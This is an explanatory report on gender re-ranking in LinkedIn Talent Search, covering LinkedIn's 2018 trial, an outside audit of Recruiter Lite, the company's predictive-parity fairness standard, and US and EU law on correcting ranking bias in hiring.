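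Wantedly assigned its lists at random but didn't trace what happened to the people it boosted. Jobindex recorded whom recruiters viewed, clicked and contacted, but without random assignment. A platform that combined random assignment with this tracking, and then asked employers whom they hired, could test directly where between the list and the job a correction stops working.

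## LinkedIn Talent Search: company results and an outside audit

LinkedIn tested fair re-ranking in a randomised trial on live searches in LinkedIn Talent Search, and outside researchers later audited the tool. Recruiters use it to search for members by skills, job title, location and other criteria. It is part of LinkedIn Recruiter, a paid product.

### Where the re-ranking goes

For each search, an engine called Galene retrieves members whose profiles match the recruiter's criteria, and machine-learning models then score them. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs this process from LinkedIn's publications, reports that the score reflects both how qualified a member seems and how likely they are to answer a recruiter. A strong candidate who rarely answers messages can therefore rank low.

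Geyik and colleagues added re-ranking by gender to the scoring stage. The system uses inferred gender to calculate the shares of men and women among all the matches, and sets those shares as the target. If 30% of the matches are women, DetGreedy's target is 30% women in every prefix. Scoring has two rounds. One model picks a shortlist and another orders it, and the system re-ranks after each round. Without the first re-ranking, the shortlist might contain too few women for the second re-ranking to meet the target.

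The target depends on who matches the search. If women list fewer skills on their profiles than men with the same experience, fewer of them match and the target for women falls. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches as qualified. On that assumption, the rule gives qualified men and women the same chance of appearing near the top.

LinkedIn preferred re-ranking to fair training mainly for practical reasons. Re-ranking works with any scoring model, and engineers can add it as a separate component. It can also run after business rules, such as one that removes people who already work at the recruiter's company. Such rules could upset a balance achieved in training.

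Before the live trial, the team compared its algorithms in simulations. Every group had 100 candidates with scores from the same distribution, so sorting by score gave the groups roughly equal shares, while the target shares were random. All the algorithms came much closer to the targets than sorting did, though DetGreedy missed them by more than the others did. The simulations tested how well each algorithm could hit an arbitrary target, but not whether re-ranking can correct biased scores.

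### The 2018 trial

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked results to a random half of its Recruiter users, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands. The other half saw results sorted by score.

| Measure | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages recruiters sent | – | Within 1% |
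| Messages candidates accepted | – | Within 1% |

With natural logarithms, these MinSkew values mean that the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its target share to 99%. The 99% is close to the best possible result because a list can't contain fractions of people. For example, if the target is 40.5 women in the first 100, a list with 40 has a MinSkew of −0.012.

These percentages may be wrong. Geyik and colleagues define skew with natural logarithms, but their worked example gives the logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value. If they also used base 10 in the trial, the change was from 55% to 97.5%.

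The numbers of messages sent and accepted did not change significantly, so LinkedIn extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide. These totals show that the change did not discourage recruiters, but not whether it helped women, because Geyik and colleagues did not report how many messages went to each gender. The totals would be the same whether recruiters wrote to more women and fewer men or kept contacting the same people. The trial did not measure who was hired.

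### An audit from outside

Behzad and colleagues collected their data between December 2024 and May 2025, without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. The full Recruiter product costs thousands of dollars a year and requires a meeting with a LinkedIn representative, so they used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month. It has several restrictions:

- It covers only people within three steps of the account holder's network, which the team estimated at 4.5 million members. Others can appear in the results, but without their names or details.
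- It shows at most 1,000 results per search and 2,000 different people per day.
- It doesn't show who is open to job offers.

The team ran 78 searches from New York and collected results for about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches used a general job title, such as "paralegal" or "civil engineer", and covered the first 200 results. For the other 38, which were more specific, a language model turned real job advertisements into search terms, and the researchers narrowed these until each search returned no more than 1,000 results. They repeated most searches on five days to see how the lists changed.

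The researchers inferred gender from first names, using American birth records and two commercial services. These labels agreed with their own judgements in 95% of 5,700 profiles. Race was much harder to infer. With four categories, the automatic labels matched human judgements only 65.5% of the time. Merging everyone except non-Hispanic White people into one group raised this to 72%, still too low for a sensitive measure like MinSkew.

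### Who appeared on the first page

Women were under-represented on the first page (the first 25 places) in nearly every job-specific search. Behzad and colleagues describe the gap as close to zero in almost every search after about place 75. They also calculated the average MinSkew across 72 searches. The last row of the table shows what a random order would give on average for a search with 500 matches, 30% of them women.

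| First k places | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MinSkew in the audit | −0.360 | −0.278 | −0.247 | −0.213 |
| Worse-off gender's share of its target | 70% | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| MinSkew of a random order (example) | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.08 |

Part of the early gap is unavoidable because of rounding. If the target is 40% women, the closest the first three places can come is one woman, or 33%. After Behzad and colleagues subtracted the smallest possible skew at each place, women were still clearly under-represented near the top. Rounding matters much less by the end of the first page. In the example with 30% women, DetGreedy would put seven or eight women in the first 25 places, so MinSkew could not fall below −0.07.

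Wrong gender labels can't easily explain the rest. Suppose LinkedIn had balanced a list perfectly by its own labels, but the auditors' labels differed at random for one person in ten. In a search with about 30% women, the auditors would measure an average MinSkew of about −0.06 in the first 100 results. They found −0.213.

The claim that the gap disappears further down is less secure. In the job-specific searches, the average shortfall did not shrink:

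| First k places | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's shortfall, percentage points | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Men's shortfall, percentage points | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

(Both groups can fall short because some places go to people whose gender the auditors didn't know. In a random order, each group's shortfall was about three points.)

In the general searches, the difference between women and men almost vanished after the first page. But the auditors could see only 200 results for these searches, so they had to take the target from those results or from national employment figures. When the target is a group's share of the first 200 results, the gap must close by place 200, whatever the order. Small pools have a similar effect, and six of the eight job-specific searches with the most complete data had only 111 to 166 candidates, so the first 100 places covered most of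 the pool.

The direction of the gap also varied by occupation. Women were under-represented near the top in general searches for software developers and construction managers, but men were under-represented there in searches for human resources managers and interior designers. The results for race showed no consistent pattern.

### Turnover from day to day

A recruiter who repeats a search the next day sees a partly different list. In the job-specific searches, 45% of the women in the first 25 places had dropped out of them a day later, compared with 38% of the men. After adjusting for the number of days between searches, Behzad and colleagues found that women were 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 and 4 points more likely to drop out of the first 50. They found no significant difference for the first 75 or 100.

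The auditors couldn't tell why people left the first page. Some may have found jobs, and LinkedIn may have moved others down to give recruiters fresh names. The women on the first page may also have tended to be nearer the bottom, where a small change in score is enough to push someone off.

Faster turnover doesn't necessarily reduce the attention women get as a group. If a page shows seven women every day, replacing them more often means that more women appear, but each for a shorter time. This puts a woman at a disadvantage if a recruiter sees her on Monday and returns to the list on Thursday, because she may no longer be on it.

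### Does the 2019 method still run?

Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some kind of re-ranking by group, because the gaps shrink further down the list. That pattern is weak evidence, since gaps also shrink in small pools and in lists measured against their own first 200 places. Dips and peaks in the skew near places 25, 50 and 75 are more suggestive. They might mean LinkedIn now balances or optimises each page as a unit, though the team couldn't confirm this.

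The audit is good evidence that Recruiter Lite's lists did not meet the 2019 rule under the auditors' labels and targets. DetGreedy should keep women less than one person short of their target in every prefix, but the shortfall was often more than one person.

This doesn't prove that LinkedIn has dropped the method. LinkedIn might balance men and women among all matching members, including those outside the account holder's network. It might use different gender labels, reorder the list after balancing it, or apply the method only in the full Recruiter product.

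Comparing the audit with LinkedIn's own figures doesn't settle the matter either. The audit's average of −0.213 for the first 100 is much closer to LinkedIn's result before re-ranking (−0.259) than after it (−0.011). But if LinkedIn's figures use base-10 logarithms, they correspond to −0.596 and −0.025 on the auditors' scale, which would put the audit's result closer to the re-ranked one. The auditors also wrote their own searches, while LinkedIn measured those of real recruiters.

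A test with invented profiles that differ only in gender could give a clearer answer. The researchers tried to create some, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered the attempt. They ask LinkedIn to let auditors use test profiles that real recruiters can't see, and to publish more about its current methods.

### Equal scores for equal outcomes

LinkedIn has since adopted a different standard for its algorithms. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, divide fairness into two parts. "Equal AI treatment" requires algorithms to treat equally qualified people the same, whatever their group. "Product equity" covers wider efforts to improve results for disadvantaged groups, such as telling recruiters that a search returns few women or letting them hide names and photos. They count the gender re-ranking in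 Talent Search as product equity.

The test for equal treatment is predictive parity. If Y is the outcome the model tries to predict, Ŷ is its score and A is the person's group, then

$$Y \perp A \mid \hat{Y}$$

This means that, among people with the same score, the outcome doesn't depend on their group. If women with a score of 0.3 get good outcomes more often than men with the same score, the model underrates women at that score.

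Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, derived this test from the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination. They say comparing group averages doesn't work, because the averages can differ even when both groups face the same threshold. Suppose an employer hires everyone with at least a 60% chance of doing well. In their example, the people hired from one group succeed 75% of the time and those from the other 78%, only because the second group has relatively more strong candidates. Comparing people with equal scores avoids this problem.

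They applied the test to two LinkedIn systems, in versions the company has since retired. The system that notified members about new jobs had underrated men, and correcting it would have sent men 17% more notifications and women 22% fewer. The system that suggests people to connect with had underrated women, and correcting it would have moved women up by an average of 0.43 places. We can't draw conclusions about Talent Search from either result.

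LinkedIn tries to correct such errors without using group labels, but this can fail. A feature called People Also Viewed, which suggests similar profiles, also underrated women. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues measured how well different remedies closed the gap:

| Remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| More features, without gender | 13.1% |
| Best selection of features, without gender | 10.7% |
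| Gender added as a feature | 2.8% |
| Scores adjusted separately for men and women | 0% |

They chose the last remedy. In a live test, it raised profile actions, such as clicks on the suggested profiles, by 2%. Women also accepted 23.4% of the connection requests they received, instead of 20.3%. LinkedIn therefore does use gender labels in some rankings, but as a last resort and to make scores equally accurate for men and women.

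LinkedIn has far fewer labels for race. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity, so the company estimates these as probabilities to measure bias, then discards the estimates. Behzad and colleagues describe this as a way to check fairness without giving anyone a fixed label. The method isn't designed for deciding whom to move up in the ranking.

Predictive parity can be unfair when the outcome a model predicts is itself biased. Suppose recruiters respond well to 20% of the men they see but, out of prejudice, to only 10% of equally able women. An accurate model gives the women half the men's score and ranks every man above every woman, yet it still satisfies predictive parity. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that their standard can preserve existing inequality, and call this a conscious choice. They suggest using a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to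 show people the model may have underrated. This would help if the model lacks data on some people, but not if recruiters keep rejecting them.

The gap in the audit is therefore compatible with LinkedIn's later standard. If men's scores are higher and accurately predict how recruiters and candidates respond, predictive parity allows men a larger share of the first page than of the pool. Outsiders can't check whether this is true, because only LinkedIn can see the responses.

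### United States law

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues note that law and policy offer no clear process for using demographic data to correct a model. American employment law forbids treating people differently because of their race or sex, so any method that moves people up or down by group carries legal risk. The law can also forbid disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group and the employer can't justify it. This gives companies a reason to look for gaps and correct them.

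The most direct obstacle to re-ranking is a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. It bars employers and employment agencies from adjusting the scores or altering the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A recruiter search might not count as such a test, or a platform as an employment agency. But a company that re-ranks by sex or race takes a legal risk, even if its aim is to correct a bias. The law leaves more room for corrections by age. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age discrimination law does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones.

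The federal government has also become less willing to act on disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against federal agencies' use of the theory, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expected state agencies and private plaintiffs to bring more claims as a result.

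In the leading private case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools screened out applicants by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court accepted that using AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" could count as one policy, even though employers used the tools differently. A ranking can therefore be part of a discrimination claim even if the software doesn't reject anyone.

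Workday argued in January 2026 that applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported. The judge again refused to dismiss the case, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. In its latest filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asks the court to break up this group and to reject wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. It argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer sets up the tools differently and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated and will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets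 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that play a substantial part in hiring or promotion, and employers must publish a summary. The audit must measure bias by sex and race, but the law sets no passing mark. The law covers only people who have applied for a specific job, so it does not cover a recruiter's search through LinkedIn profiles.

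An audit of another company's product shows how little such a summary can reveal about a ranking. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers a model from Eightfold that scores how well candidates match a job. The main measure is the share of each group that scores above the median. This was 62.4% for women and 59.9% for men, and dividing the lower figure by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.96. (The summary has 0.932, which doesn't match its own rates.)

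A comparison at the median is a poor measure of the gap at the top of a list. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores were 0.3 standard deviations apart, the impact ratio would be 0.76 for a cutoff at the higher group's average but 0.47 for a cutoff two standard deviations above that average. An employer who interviews a few people from the top could therefore see a much larger gap than the audit measured.

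The audit also left out 53 million applications, 71% of the total, because the applicants' gender was unknown. The remaining applications may not be typical. More than half of the men and more than half of the women scored above the median, which can happen only if the missing applicants scored lower or if Eightfold also counted scores equal to the median.

Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills reports that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with the city's enforcement of the law. Connecticut took a different approach in October 2026, with a law that stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

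### European Union law

In the EU, a company that wants to re-rank people by group has to consider both data protection and equality law. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data such as race. It doesn't give this protection to sex or age, but a company still needs a lawful reason to use that data.

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act also lets providers process specially protected data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if no other data will do. This permission doesn't settle whether a company may rank someone higher because of their group.

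That question falls under equality law, which allows some positive action for the under-represented sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave priority to equally qualified women. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted such a priority if the employer also considers each male candidate's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred a less qualified candidate. DetGreedy is hard to reconcile with these limits, because it reorders candidates automatically and can put a lower-scoring woman above a higher-scoring man. But the cases concerned appointments, and a recruiter can still contact anyone on a search list.

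For company boards, EU law goes further and sometimes requires a preference for the under-represented sex. A 2022 directive set large listed companies a target of filling 40% of non-executive seats or 33% of all board seats with members of that sex by June 2026. Companies that fall short must normally choose the candidate of that sex when two candidates are equally qualified. This rule only breaks ties between individuals, so it would not justify re-ranking a whole list to match a group's share.
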